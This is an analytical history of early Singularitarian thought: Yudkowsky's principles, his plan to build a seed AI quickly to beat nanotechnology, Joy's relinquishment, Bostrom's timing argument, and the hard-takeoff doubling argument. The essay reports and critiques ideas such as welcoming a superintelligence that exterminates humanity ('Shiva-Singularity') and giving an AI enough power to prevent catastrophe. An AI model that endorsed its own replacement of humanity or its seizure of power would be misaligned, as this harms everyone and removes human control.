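Yudkowsky saw the Singularity as a natural event that technology would trigger, and he wanted Singularitarians to describe it that way. He distinguished technology, which you use by pressing a button, from magic, which you use by chanting a spell. He defined ultratechnology as doing "something really cool" by pressing a button, and included AI, the alteration of brain cells and direct links between brains and computers.

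This rule is mainly about wording. A Christian who expects the Singularity to set off Armageddon can be a Singularitarian, provided she keeps the two terms separate and calls only the technological event the Singularity. Ideally, she should mention her belief once and then keep quiet about it. If her real aim is to bring about Armageddon, she should call herself an Armageddonist. Her faith may motivate her, but it must not affect the engineering. She may pray before starting work, for example, but may not leave out a safety check in the belief that God will protect the machine.

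Yudkowsky was strict about this because he expected publicity to attract people with mystical ideas, and he thought the concept would no longer be coherent if "Singularity" could mean any of the many prophecies about higher minds. He wanted members to regard anyone who broke the rule as a "poser". He did not object in principle to magic that worked. If he became convinced he had found a ritual for creating an AI, he would perform it at once, but he saw no reason in history to expect one.

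He admitted that the boundary between natural and mystical events is not very clear philosophically, and asking whether someone pressed a button does not settle every case. For example, Vinge had suggested that a large computer network might "wake up" along with its users. This would be a natural event in a technological system, even though nobody would have pressed a button to make it happen.

The movement also used religious language despite the rule. Yudkowsky named his fifth principle Apotheosis, which means raising a human being to the rank of a god.

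### Globalism and the would-be first upload

Globalism requires Singularitarians to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky's test case is a woman who hopes to be the first person to upload her mind into a computer, because she believes that whoever does so first will win everything.

If she succeeds, the result will count as a Singularity. She thinks it desirable and is working towards it, so she seems to meet the core definition. Yudkowsky still classed her as a posthumanist rather than a Singularitarian, because the "Singularity" in "Singularitarian" refers to the event as the vast majority of humanity would experience it.

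Suppose she holds the same belief about the first upload but would be just as happy if another Singularitarian uploaded first. Yudkowsky appears to count her as a Singularitarian, since he wrote that people may believe the first group to develop AI will control the universe, as long as they are willing to let a fellow Singularitarian develop it. She is ready to share the common fate because she is ready to be one of the losers, but the outcome for everyone else is no better than before.

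The rule therefore does more to stop Singularitarians from competing with each other than to protect other people. Preventing this competition was an important part of its purpose, since Yudkowsky wanted each member to count another's success as their own. The April 1999 charter of his first Singularitarian mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, likewise bases the list on the members' "common interest in the success of each other's efforts".

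Yudkowsky doubted that a private Singularity was possible. He thought the forces involved would be too large for differences between humans to matter, and would affect everyone in the same way, like a tidal wave washing across a pond. He thought that expecting these forces to single out some people for reward meant imagining them on a human scale.

However, the size of a force does not determine who benefits from it. A superintelligence could favour five named people as easily as everyone. Its actions would depend on its goals, which its makers might well have chosen to benefit themselves. Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong. He wrote that if the evidence showed that the first group would win everything, then "a fact's a fact", and Globalism would still be a condition for using the name "Singularitarian".

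### Apotheosis

The first descriptive principle describes Yudkowsky's highest hope, that every human being might grow in mind and character forever and without limit, or perhaps go on to some greater adventure that nobody can yet conceive. He called this a possibility rather than a promise, and he did not expect it to be every Singularitarian's first priority.

Apotheosis was meant to appeal to both selfish and altruistic members. Yudkowsky hoped that even the most selfish transhumanists would think it at least as much fun to raise everyone to godhood as to be the only god. His own motive was the amount of suffering in the world. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year, and that most people avoid thinking about it because there seems to be nothing they can do. He felt he could look at any starving beggar or abused child without guilt because he was working to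 end all such suffering.

This relief from guilt does not depend on whether the work succeeds. Yudkowsky wrote that all a person has to do is "try to help save the world", so someone who works hard on the wrong plan would feel it just as much. The feeling may well have helped people keep working, but it isn't evidence that their plan was good.

He also wrote openly about how the hope might fail. The most common way he could think of was that superintelligences would have no reason to be fond of humanity and would break people up for spare atoms. He then considered that they might be right to do so, meaning that people intelligent enough to understand the issues would agree and commit suicide.

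He had not settled whether there is an objective answer about what is good. If there is, he refused to hope for any Apotheosis that went against it; otherwise, he would choose Apotheosis as the meaning. So even his most optimistic principle was conditional, and a sufficiently wise machine might show that human happiness was the wrong thing to want.

### Solidarity and the "Shiva-Singularity"

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity is in the interest of the whole human race, not only of those who like the idea. He reasoned that humanity cannot go on forever with minds at the present level. Sooner or later someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and it is better for the superintelligence to come first because "intelligence can have conscience". He also based his case for speed on this argument.

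He supported the claim that humanity cannot stand still with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems old and large enough to have produced many. The argument runs:

1. Suppose that an intelligent species could survive indefinitely without creating anything more intelligent than itself.
2. Some species older than ours would then have done so, and would have spread through the universe, Earth included.
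3. No such species is here.
4. So no species can survive indefinitely in this way, however disciplined it is.

The second step assumes that there have been many earlier species, which nobody knows. The same argument also applies equally to species that do create superintelligences, since they would presumably spread too, and more quickly, and they are not here either. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty and said that he could not think of any outcome for an intelligent species, from a complete success to a complete fizzle, that was consistent with empty skies. But if no outcome is consistent with them, the empty skies give no reason to prefer the Singularity to the alternatives.

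He then considered the worst case, in which people knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including every Singularitarian. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, and suggested that it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". If people had to die, he saw more point in their dying to bring a superior being into existence than in dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

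Yudkowsky's comparison with old age is misleading. Old age kills people one at a time, and they usually leave others behind who carry on, whereas a Shiva-Singularity would leave nobody. The two are alike only if humanity is going to die out soon anyway, which Yudkowsky thought likely unless a superintelligence came first. But the longer humanity would otherwise survive, the worse a Shiva-Singularity would be by comparison, and even a few more centuries would mean many billions of lives.

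He also assumed that the superintelligence would be better. The only fact given about it is that it kills everyone, which is no reason to think it would be better. It might then do something wonderful, or it might fill the galaxy with something worthless. Saying that all of humanity "could" share the goal also doesn't show that they would, and few people outside the movement had heard of the question.

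Yudkowsky hedged the passage. He wrote "might", called this outcome much less attractive than Apotheosis, and stressed that the best available action is sometimes not a good one. He raised this outcome partly because he thought people who openly face a frightening possibility become calmer and more confident about the future.

Still, the passage shows that Yudkowsky's test was only whether people would share the same fate, even if that fate was terrible. Someone who wants a superintelligence to replace humanity, herself included, satisfies Globalism, but someone who wants to become a superintelligence alone and leave everyone else exactly as they are does not.

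### Intelligence

The principle of Intelligence partly explains what could make the destroyer "something better". Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality" because, he reasoned, morality depends on decisions and decisions depend on thought.

Yudkowsky argued for this by pointing out that a dog could not have understood an ape and Socrates could not have predicted the 1800s. He thought virtually everyone he could look back on, including himself a few years earlier, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they lacked later arguments. He believed at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found as he had already found. If so, humans are probably too young a species to know the ultimate grounds for making choices, and the sensible course is to create minds that can find out. He called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian.

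He added that nobody can argue against the "sovereignty of intelligence" without relying on it, because anyone who offers a clever objection admits that people who could not think of it would have been mistaken.

This is a good argument for respecting intelligence as a way of finding answers, but it doesn't establish that an intelligent being will want to act on them. A skilled swindler may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. It also doesn't show that the next stage will be better. If everyone in the past was wrong about the most important questions, Singularitarians could be wrong about the Singularity. Yudkowsky saw this and asked why people think their own picture of the Singularity is right, but he took the likelihood of error as another reason to go ahead.

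The revised 2001 text contains both Yudkowsky's older confidence and his newer doubt. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical". He still thought this "probably true", but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human being. Under Solidarity, he wrote that people could rely on intelligence not to be "blindly destructive". But a superintelligence that took humans apart for their atoms would not be acting blindly, because it would know what it was doing and have a use for the atoms.

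By then he was trying to combine the two attitudes through design. He wrote that a Friendly AI should equal or exceed humans at philosophy instead of just following one brand of altruism. It could then correct its programmers' moral mistakes. But its builders would still have to make it care about the corrections, because intelligence alone would not. This point was central to his later change of mind about machine ethics.

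The principle also applies to ordinary human thinking. Yudkowsky accepted that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour, never excuse muddled thinking because it helped the cause, and let "That's stupid" overrule any ideology, including Singularitarianism. He acknowledged that this promise is not enough without the ability to tell intelligence from stupidity, and he left that skill for another web page.

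### Independence: Alice, Bob and Carol

Under the principle of Independence, each Singularitarian treats the Singularity as a personal goal that does not depend on anyone else's help or permission, and would keep pursuing it even if every other Singularitarian died. Singularitarians therefore work together only because their goals coincide, which Yudkowsky called having "shared ulterior motives".

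The Singularitarian Principles give an example with three people. Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has a skill. Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In ordinary life, Alice would be Bob's patron and Bob would be Carol's boss, so Bob would owe Alice gratitude, and Carol would owe Bob gratitude and obedience.

Yudkowsky denied all of this. In his view, Alice pays Bob because she wants the Singularity for herself, so she is using him as much as helping him. Carol is using Bob too, because his money lets her spend more time writing AIs. None of them has done another a favour or ranks above the others. He thought that gratitude and rank come from instincts that evolved in small hunter-gatherer bands, and that Singularitarians could cooperate better by ignoring those instincts, as AIs would.

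The example works smoothly because the three agree about everything. If Carol decided halfway through that Bob's design was dangerous, they would still share the goal but disagree about the means. Because Bob controls the money, Carol would have to follow his instructions or be replaced, much as if he were her boss. Alice has a similar problem, since she may not be able to tell whether Bob's plan is any good and needs some way to hold him to account. A project to build a superintelligence leaves plenty of room for bitter disagreements about means, even among people who share the goal.

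Yudkowsky was less sure of Independence than of the other principles. He warned that it might reflect his own philosophy more than a shared one, called it controversial, and said it remained to be seen how well such equality would work in practice.

The principle also raises a question about his own authority. He claimed no particular authority to define the Principles and said being a Singularitarian was a personal decision, not a communal one. Yet in the same text he redefined the movement's name, declared two conditions necessary, told members whom to regard as posers, and said he hoped to shape them.

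A list member who used the name den Otter noticed this before the Principles were finished. On the day Yudkowsky suggested Nonsuppression, den Otter asked in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, "Surely you're not trying to monopolize the definition of Singularitarianism?" Yudkowsky's reply, a little over an hour later, answered most of den Otter's points one by one but did not address this one.

A year later John Grigg joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky protested in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. If people cared what he thought, he said, it was only because they were "walking in the same direction". He then told Grigg to read his own Principles, paying particular attention to Independence. The same message mentions that John Smart had asked for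 a formal vote on whether to call the group "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", so at least one member thought the group should decide its name.

Other members seem to have been unsure how binding the Principles were. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley introduced them as qualities that almost all Singularitarians have "(or should, anyway ;-))", but a few questions later he described them as just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

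Yudkowsky's disclaimer was probably sincere, and he could not make anyone obey. But the principle of Independence covers only authority that people grant to a leader or an organisation. The person who writes a small group's definitions, and whose essays newcomers read to learn what the group thinks, has a good deal of influence without anyone granting it.

### Nonsuppression

The last principle forbids using coercion to hold back other people's technologies. It came out of an argument on the Extropians list. Edwin Evans had written that he would not object if governments banned the sale of nanotechnology's essential tools, since this might postpone a disaster. Yudkowsky replied by quoting the principles of the "Transtopians", a small group founded by den Otter, who wanted to monitor AI research and curb it "if necessary". Yudkowsky feared that supporters of AI and supporters of nanotechnology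 would be so busy sabotaging each other that some disaster would overtake them all.

He gave four reasons for the rule in the finished text. Bans push dangerous work into the hands of rogue states and terrorists. Fear of one technology spreads to the others, which he compared to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. People do not understand the future well enough to know which technologies to stop. Transhumanists gain more by leaving each other alone than by fighting.

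He described the last reason as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Here one camp thinks AI will save the world and nanotechnology will destroy it, and the other thinks the reverse. Both make progress if they hold back, but if they sabotage each other, both fail and less far-sighted organisations end up in charge.

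Mutual restraint is fragile in a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side is tempted to cheat, and it lasts only if cheating is penalized. This helps explain Yudkowsky's exception for projects that attack first.

The comparison fails if one camp expects the other's technology to kill everyone, because that camp would be no better off leaving the other alone than fighting it. Den Otter made this point in a second reply to Yudkowsky, writing that mutual sabotage would probably get everyone killed, "but so would letting you do your AI thing". He first suggested talking individual scientists out of dangerous research, rather than seeking government bans, which he expected people to evade. Nonsuppression allows such persuasion, since Yudkowsky defined suppression as coercion, or as trying to crush competitors instead of converting them. Den Otter also hinted at harsher measures for those who would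 not listen, and those measures would break the rule.

Nuclear weapons were a harder case for Yudkowsky. Den Otter thought that suppressing their spread had been an excellent idea, and that otherwise people would probably not be alive to discuss it. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that suppressing the creation of a technology only does more damage, but he was fully in favour of suppressing its proliferation. Once Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, had the technology working, he would want the company to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology.

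Another list member was appalled and called both men "control freaks". Yudkowsky answered that he had no interest in any other kind of power from nanotechnology, and that he would much prefer AI, which would make global surveillance unnecessary. But he argued that whoever got nanotechnology first had a duty to stop it spreading "by any means necessary", because the first person to use force in a world with nanotechnology might wipe out everyone else. In the Principles he kept the distinction between creation and proliferation, in a parenthesis about nuclear weapons, but left out the idea of conquering the world.

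Whether work counts as development or proliferation depends on who is judging it. If a second country starts to develop nanotechnology after Zyvex has succeeded, that country would call its work research and development, but Zyvex would call it proliferation. Den Otter thought both nanotechnology and AI would be much harder to contain than bombs, so the best way to prevent their spread was to delay them as long as possible. Under Yudkowsky's 1999 position, nobody should stop a laboratory from working on nanotechnology until a rival succeeded. The rival should then stop it, by force if necessary.

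## Why did Singularitarians want the Singularity as soon as possible?

Nonsuppression forbade Singularitarians to hold nanotechnology back, so their remaining way of dealing with it was to finish an AI first. Yudkowsky made the case for hurrying partly in the Principles and partly in "The Plan to Singularity". Put together, his argument runs:

1. As he argued under Solidarity, someone will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
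2. The likeliest superweapon is nanotechnology. At the current pace it will arrive before AI, and a war fought with it could kill everyone.
3. A superintelligence could prevent such a war.
4. Bans would not remove the danger, because they would leave the work to worse people.
5. Meanwhile about 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to save them.
6. So anyone who can speed up AI should do so.

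The daily deaths are a separate reason for speed, which would apply even without dangerous weapons. The rest of the argument is about survival, and it depends on a superintelligence being both able and willing to stop a war. Yudkowsky included the ability in his goal when he wrote in the Plan that Singularitarians pursue the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", which requires more than creating a smarter mind. His case that it would be willing rested mostly on the hope that an AI, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience.

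### The race with nanotechnology

The nanotechnology that worried Yudkowsky was the kind Drexler had described, in which molecular machines called assemblers could build almost anything atom by atom, including more assemblers. He was less afraid of an accident than of deliberately designed weapons. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a message to the Extropians list, estimated how long various applications would take after the first assembler:

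- three months for self-replicating weapons;
- six months for spaceships;
- one year for defences against accidental runaway replicators;
- two years for a working lunar colony;
- four years for uploading a human mind.

He thought nobody would ever have a defence against the weapons. If this order was right, people would not have time to escape into space, which den Otter hoped to do.

Nuclear deterrence works, when it does, because a country that attacks first can still expect to be destroyed in return. A January 1999 message to the same list, *Re: Major Technologies*, gives reasons why this would fail with nanotechnology. A country could develop the weapons with less warning to its rivals, gain more by using them, and have a better chance of winning with a first strike. Yudkowsky also relied on Mark Gubrud's paper "Nanotechnology and International Security". Gubrud expected that rivals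 of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to build up their forces first, and that older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable. But in his scenario advanced AI automates military production and is therefore part of the danger, which makes it harder to present AI as the solution to the threat from nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that he found it hard to picture the descent into war in detail, and that he could find no account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage or how long the software would take. His confidence that war would follow therefore rested on guesses about both politics and engineering. As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

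### Why AI and not better humans

Some list members thought he had picked the wrong technology. In July 1999 den Otter called it "reckless to the point of being suicidal" to build a seed AI and hope that it would be benevolent. He wanted to wait for uploading and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment. A member posting as paul@i2.to (1999), in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, agreed and complained that he and den Otter seemed to be in the minority. (IA stands for intelligence amplification.)

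In *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*, Yudkowsky argued against trying to slow the Singularity down. He estimated when each technology would arrive at the "current rate, no Singularity" (CRNS), meaning that work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first. His estimates were 2015 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, 2040 for uploading and 2060 for uploading available to ordinary people. Waiting for everyone to upload together would therefore mean preventing nanotechnological war for 45 years, stopping him from writing an AI for 40, and keeping dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

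Den Otter challenged these numbers, arguing that if nanotechnology was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed, it should bring uploading soon after 2015. Yudkowsky agreed, which is where his figure of four years after the first assembler comes from, but by his estimates that was still far too late. Den Otter also checked the article by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle that Yudkowsky had cited for the 2040 date, and the date was not in it. Yudkowsky conceded this but said he seemed to remember such an estimate from somewhere.

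Yudkowsky favored AI because it was easier to speed up than the other technologies, even though he did not expect it to arrive first. In the Plan, he expected to see adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015, and both AI and direct links between brains and computers by 2020. More programmers and more money can speed up an AI project, and if a government banned the work, people could at least try to continue it in secret on a network of home computers. Brain surgery needs a hospital, imaging equipment and a laboratory. It also needs volunteers, and Yudkowsky warned in a later message in the same thread that the first people to upload were likely to be more like "suicide volunteers" than winners.

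Den Otter's deeper objection was that AI was the more dangerous technology. In his reply of 24 July, he wrote that creating a Singularity to prevent a nanotechnological war was like "using a nuke against a riot". The following month he argued that people might trick or avoid mindless machines, but a superintelligence would keep finding new ways through their defences. Yudkowsky replied that it makes no difference whether something vaporises the Earth or toasts it to charcoal, since everyone dies either way, and that only the AI might choose to do neither.

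This answer works only if the AI would probably have a conscience, and he was not sure of that. He thought the nanotechnology company Zyvex was naive about weapons, and in the same message he wondered whether he was being just as naive about AI. He wrote that perhaps any technology capable of saving the world could blow it up two years earlier. If so, a faster AI project would make the disaster come sooner.

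### How the Plan was supposed to work

Yudkowsky worked out his strategy backwards. He had published a design for a seed AI in 1998, and before dawn on 28 April 1999 he realised that Flare, a new programming language he was designing, might lead to it by a series of practical steps.

He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would build the core architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. Aicore would supply the general reasoning, and other programmers would add modules for particular subjects. A module for a company's cash flow, for instance, would let the program represent the accounts, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent a plan to meet it. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done promising work in game-playing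 and circuit design.

He thought volunteers alone would be too slow, so he also wanted to start an industry. He advised against trying to replace human experts, a promise that had disappointed AI investors before. The first product would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex for pictures but no equivalent for code. Companies would adopt the tool to save money and then pay for improvements to it. An AI that was good at code would also be closer to one that could rewrite itself, so commercial work would advance the seed AI even if nobody in the industry cared about the Singularity.

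A non-profit institute would fund the final stage and rent supercomputers to run what he called the Last Program. He thought the project would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep it alive for three years. The target was 2010 at the latest, and preferably 2005.

He thought publicity had to be selective. The easiest path, he wrote, needed rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley and programmers who believed in seed AI, but no interference from politicians and no fashionable television programmes on the subject. He thought introductory articles should leave out the most shocking ideas and present the hope before the risks, which he considered fair as long as nobody used the hope to persuade readers that there were no risks. He also saw an ethical problem in leaving "the average guy" out, but considered it "somewhat moot" because everyone would hear about the Singularity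 eventually. This fits badly with the principle of Solidarity, because Singularitarians claimed to act in the interest of all humanity while their best chance depended on most people not paying attention.

Yudkowsky thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue anonymously, if governments interfered. He also had several fallbacks in case nanotechnology came first. One was to design survival stations in space in advance. He thought the most effective was to design a crude seed AI that would run on nanotechnological computers, whose enormous speed would make up for its stupidity. He even considered storing AI research where it would survive a nuclear war, so that the survivors would do better in the next race.

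The open-source part of the Plan is hard to reconcile with his fear of nanotechnology. He expected disaster if several groups had assemblers, but he was ready to give everyone the foundations of a technology he considered at least as powerful. His notes on the Plan suggest that this did not trouble him because he thought anyone bright enough to build part of the AI without his help was bright enough "to do their own navigation", his term for choosing between possible futures. That assumes clever people will also be careful, which the history of weapons research gives little reason to believe. The Singularity Institute soon dropped the open-source method.

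### Bill Joy's alternative

In April 2000, Joy (2000), a far better-known technologist, considered the same dangers and reached the opposite conclusion in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He agreed that superweapons were coming. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines can all copy themselves, whereas a bomb blows up only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but individuals or small groups would be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone.

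Joy, however, considered intelligent machines one of the dangers. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of humans to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost entirely displaced within a few thousand years of reaching the continent. Someone who accepts this comparison will not want to build a superintelligence as protection against nanotechnology.

Joy proposed that people stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons. He knew that countries would have to verify each other's compliance, and he wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

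Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the technologies were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy's own account of the danger supports his critics, because if a small group needs neither a large facility nor rare materials, inspectors will have little to find. His precedent, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, has a mixed record because the Soviet Union signed it and secretly went on making the weapons.

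Still, the example shows that a government can abandon a powerful weapon, which Vinge's account of competition had seemed to rule out. Yudkowsky replied to proposals of this kind in 1999 that he could not stop nanotechnology from being developed, only keep it from the people he was able to influence, "who are probably the best of all evils". This is a strong reason for conscientious researchers not to stop on their own, but it has less force against Joy, who wanted everyone to stop.

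Yudkowsky added in the Principles that once governments outlaw ultratechnology, "only outlaws will have ultratechnology." This assumes that the outlaws would succeed in developing it, and about as quickly as legal developers would. But he had moved his forecast for nanotechnology earlier partly because of large new investments, so he believed that funding sped up development. Withdrawing funding should then cause some delay, even if work continued elsewhere. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how much worse the remaining developers are and on what people do with the extra time. Yudkowsky also worried that fear of nanotechnology would spread to AI, but this is not an argument against Joy, who feared both.

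### What a year's delay costs

Yudkowsky thought that even a successful delay would be pointless, since humanity would face the same choice later and many people then living would have died of old age. He wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way.

The Plan's method for weighing such losses is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results for each action. As an illustration, Yudkowsky imagined one action with a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, and another with chances of 20% and 45%. He did not work the example through, but which action is better depends on the value of the futures in which neither has happened, which have probabilities of 20% and 35%. If war is worth 0 and a Singularity 1, the second action is better whenever those futures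 are worth more than a third. So the method itself does not favour speed. Yudkowsky favoured it because he thought life as we know it was unstable and would soon end in either nanotechnological war or a Singularity.

The same method gives a price for delay. The arithmetic here is a reconstruction, not Yudkowsky's own. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 55 million lives. About 6.1 billion people were alive in 2000, so each percentage point added to the chance of a good outcome saves 61 million of them on average. The delay therefore pays for those people if it raises that chance by more than about 0.9 percentage points. This rests on several assumptions:

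- a good outcome saves everyone alive at the time and ends death at once, while a bad outcome kills everyone;
- only people alive in 2000 count, and each life counts equally, whatever the person's age;
- the number of deaths per day stays the same;
- no other disaster destroys humanity during the extra year.

The figure of 0.9 slightly overstates the case for speed. It includes all 55 million people as victims of the delay, but an immediate Singularity would have saved them only if it went well. If the chance of it going well is 50%, the delay needs to add only about 0.45 points to that chance.

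Yudkowsky would have rejected the last assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that nanotechnological war kills everyone. Starting from the same 50%, a year's delay must then add about 3.1 percentage points to be justified, roughly seven times as much as before. So a real danger of war would matter far more than ordinary deaths, and without it a fairly small gain in safety would justify waiting. But if nobody spent the year studying how to give an AI good goals, 55 million people would die without any gain in safety.

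Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops a much fuller version of this argument for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and about 1,400 with it if medicine can keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

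People can also wait, so this number alone does not justify accepting such a risk immediately. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and it is also useless if safety improves so slowly that waiting barely reduces the risk. In most cases, the best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future. Under many sets of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly towards a capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

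Bostrom's conclusion is close to the early Singularitarian one, and he now defends it against Yudkowsky, who has since called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. But he qualified it in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, writing that he would not claim that counting only existing people is the correct view. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

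Counting future people makes avoiding extinction matter far more than speed. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered how many people could live if civilisation spread to other galaxies. Every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If only people alive in 2000 count, the arithmetic above makes the same reduction worth a delay of a year or two.

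The essay favours safety over speed, but someone who thinks a faster AI project is safest can accept its argument and still hurry. Yudkowsky's own first rule in the Plan was to avoid losing permanently. If future people are counted, the 150,000 daily deaths hardly affect the decision, and the case for speed depends on whether nanotechnological war was a more urgent danger than an AI with the wrong goals.

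## How did they think the Singularity would unfold?

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could prevent a nanotechnological war. An AI that stayed near human level for thirty years would have been little help, so his plan needed a hard takeoff. He expected one because he thought AIs would eventually do the research that produces better AIs, so each improvement would bring the next one sooner.

### The doubling argument

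He gave the simplest version of this idea in "Staring into the Singularity", a web essay from November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it to the Extropians list as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, later copied its opening lines onto her blog. They amount to this argument:

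1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Human researchers produce that doubling, so it takes two years of research work.
3. Suppose AIs as capable as those researchers take over. They double the speed of computers in two years, as people would have done.
4. The AIs run on these computers, so they now think twice as fast. They do the next two years of work in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three.

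Intervals of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and so on, add up to four years. Computing speed would double in each of these infinitely many intervals, so it would reach infinity four years after AIs matched human researchers. *Nanotechnology*, a list message from the same month, has the same argument with an initial doubling time of eighteen months, for a total of three years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

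The infinity need not be taken literally. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that physics limits how much information a given volume can hold, and that the volume of a civilisation spreading more slowly than light can grow no faster than the cube of time. Exponential growth in computing must therefore stop eventually. But on Yudkowsky's schedule, thirty doublings would take less than four years and make computers about a billion times faster.

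It is more doubtful that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Hanson had already raised this on the list. He suggested that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement, and he thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. (Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles every year and a half or two.)

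A simple generalisation, which is not Yudkowsky's own, shows that this is wrong. Let the first doubling take T years, and let each later doubling need r times as much work as the one before. After k doublings, the work has grown by a factor of r^k and the AIs' speed by a factor of 2^k. Counting from k = 0, the k-th interval is therefore T(r/2)^k years. If r is below 2, the intervals shrink and add up to 2T/(2 − r) years. If r is 2 or more, they do not shrink, and the total has no limit. With T = 2, the results are:

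| r | First four intervals, in years | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit: ordinary steady doubling |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | no limit: progress slows down |

When r is 2, AIs do all the research and think faster and faster, but computers improve no more quickly than they did under human researchers.

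The formula also counts only the time spent thinking. If each doubling also required three months to build and test the new machines, however fast their designers thought, the intervals would shrink towards three months instead of zero, even with r = 1. Computers would end up improving sixteenfold every year, but would never reach infinity.

William Kitchen wrote on the list that intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, but that it would then stay constant. He noticed that computers were already helping to design their successors, through simulators and automatic layout tools, and that the number of designers had grown. Researchers had therefore been getting more done each year without shortening the doubling time, which suggests that the work was getting harder.

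This objection weakens the argument but does not refute it. Suppose total research effort rose by 20% with each doubling, while the doubling time stayed the same. Then r was about 1.2, and AIs that doubled their own speed each time would still reach the limit in five years. Judging whether a runaway is possible requires knowing how much research each doubling took, which Moore's law does not specify.

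Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think it would double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl rejected even the first premise. He thought that ordinary hardware was close to saturation, that memory speed was hardly rising, and that bloated software was using up the gains. Computing power kept growing for decades afterward, so his objection now looks weaker than the others.

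### Intelligence, efficiency and power

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) describes the process through three related quantities in a seed AI, instead of the smooth series Yudkowsky had used earlier. Power is the computing available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence includes the ability to improve its own code. A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. Its power stays roughly fixed until it can design better circuits or help with nanotechnology.

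An AI's self-improvement continues only if each gain is large enough to sustain the next. If, to use invented numbers, an improvement of one unit makes possible another of half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, the AI gains two units in all and then stalls. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues. He called the point where this begins the Transcend Point.

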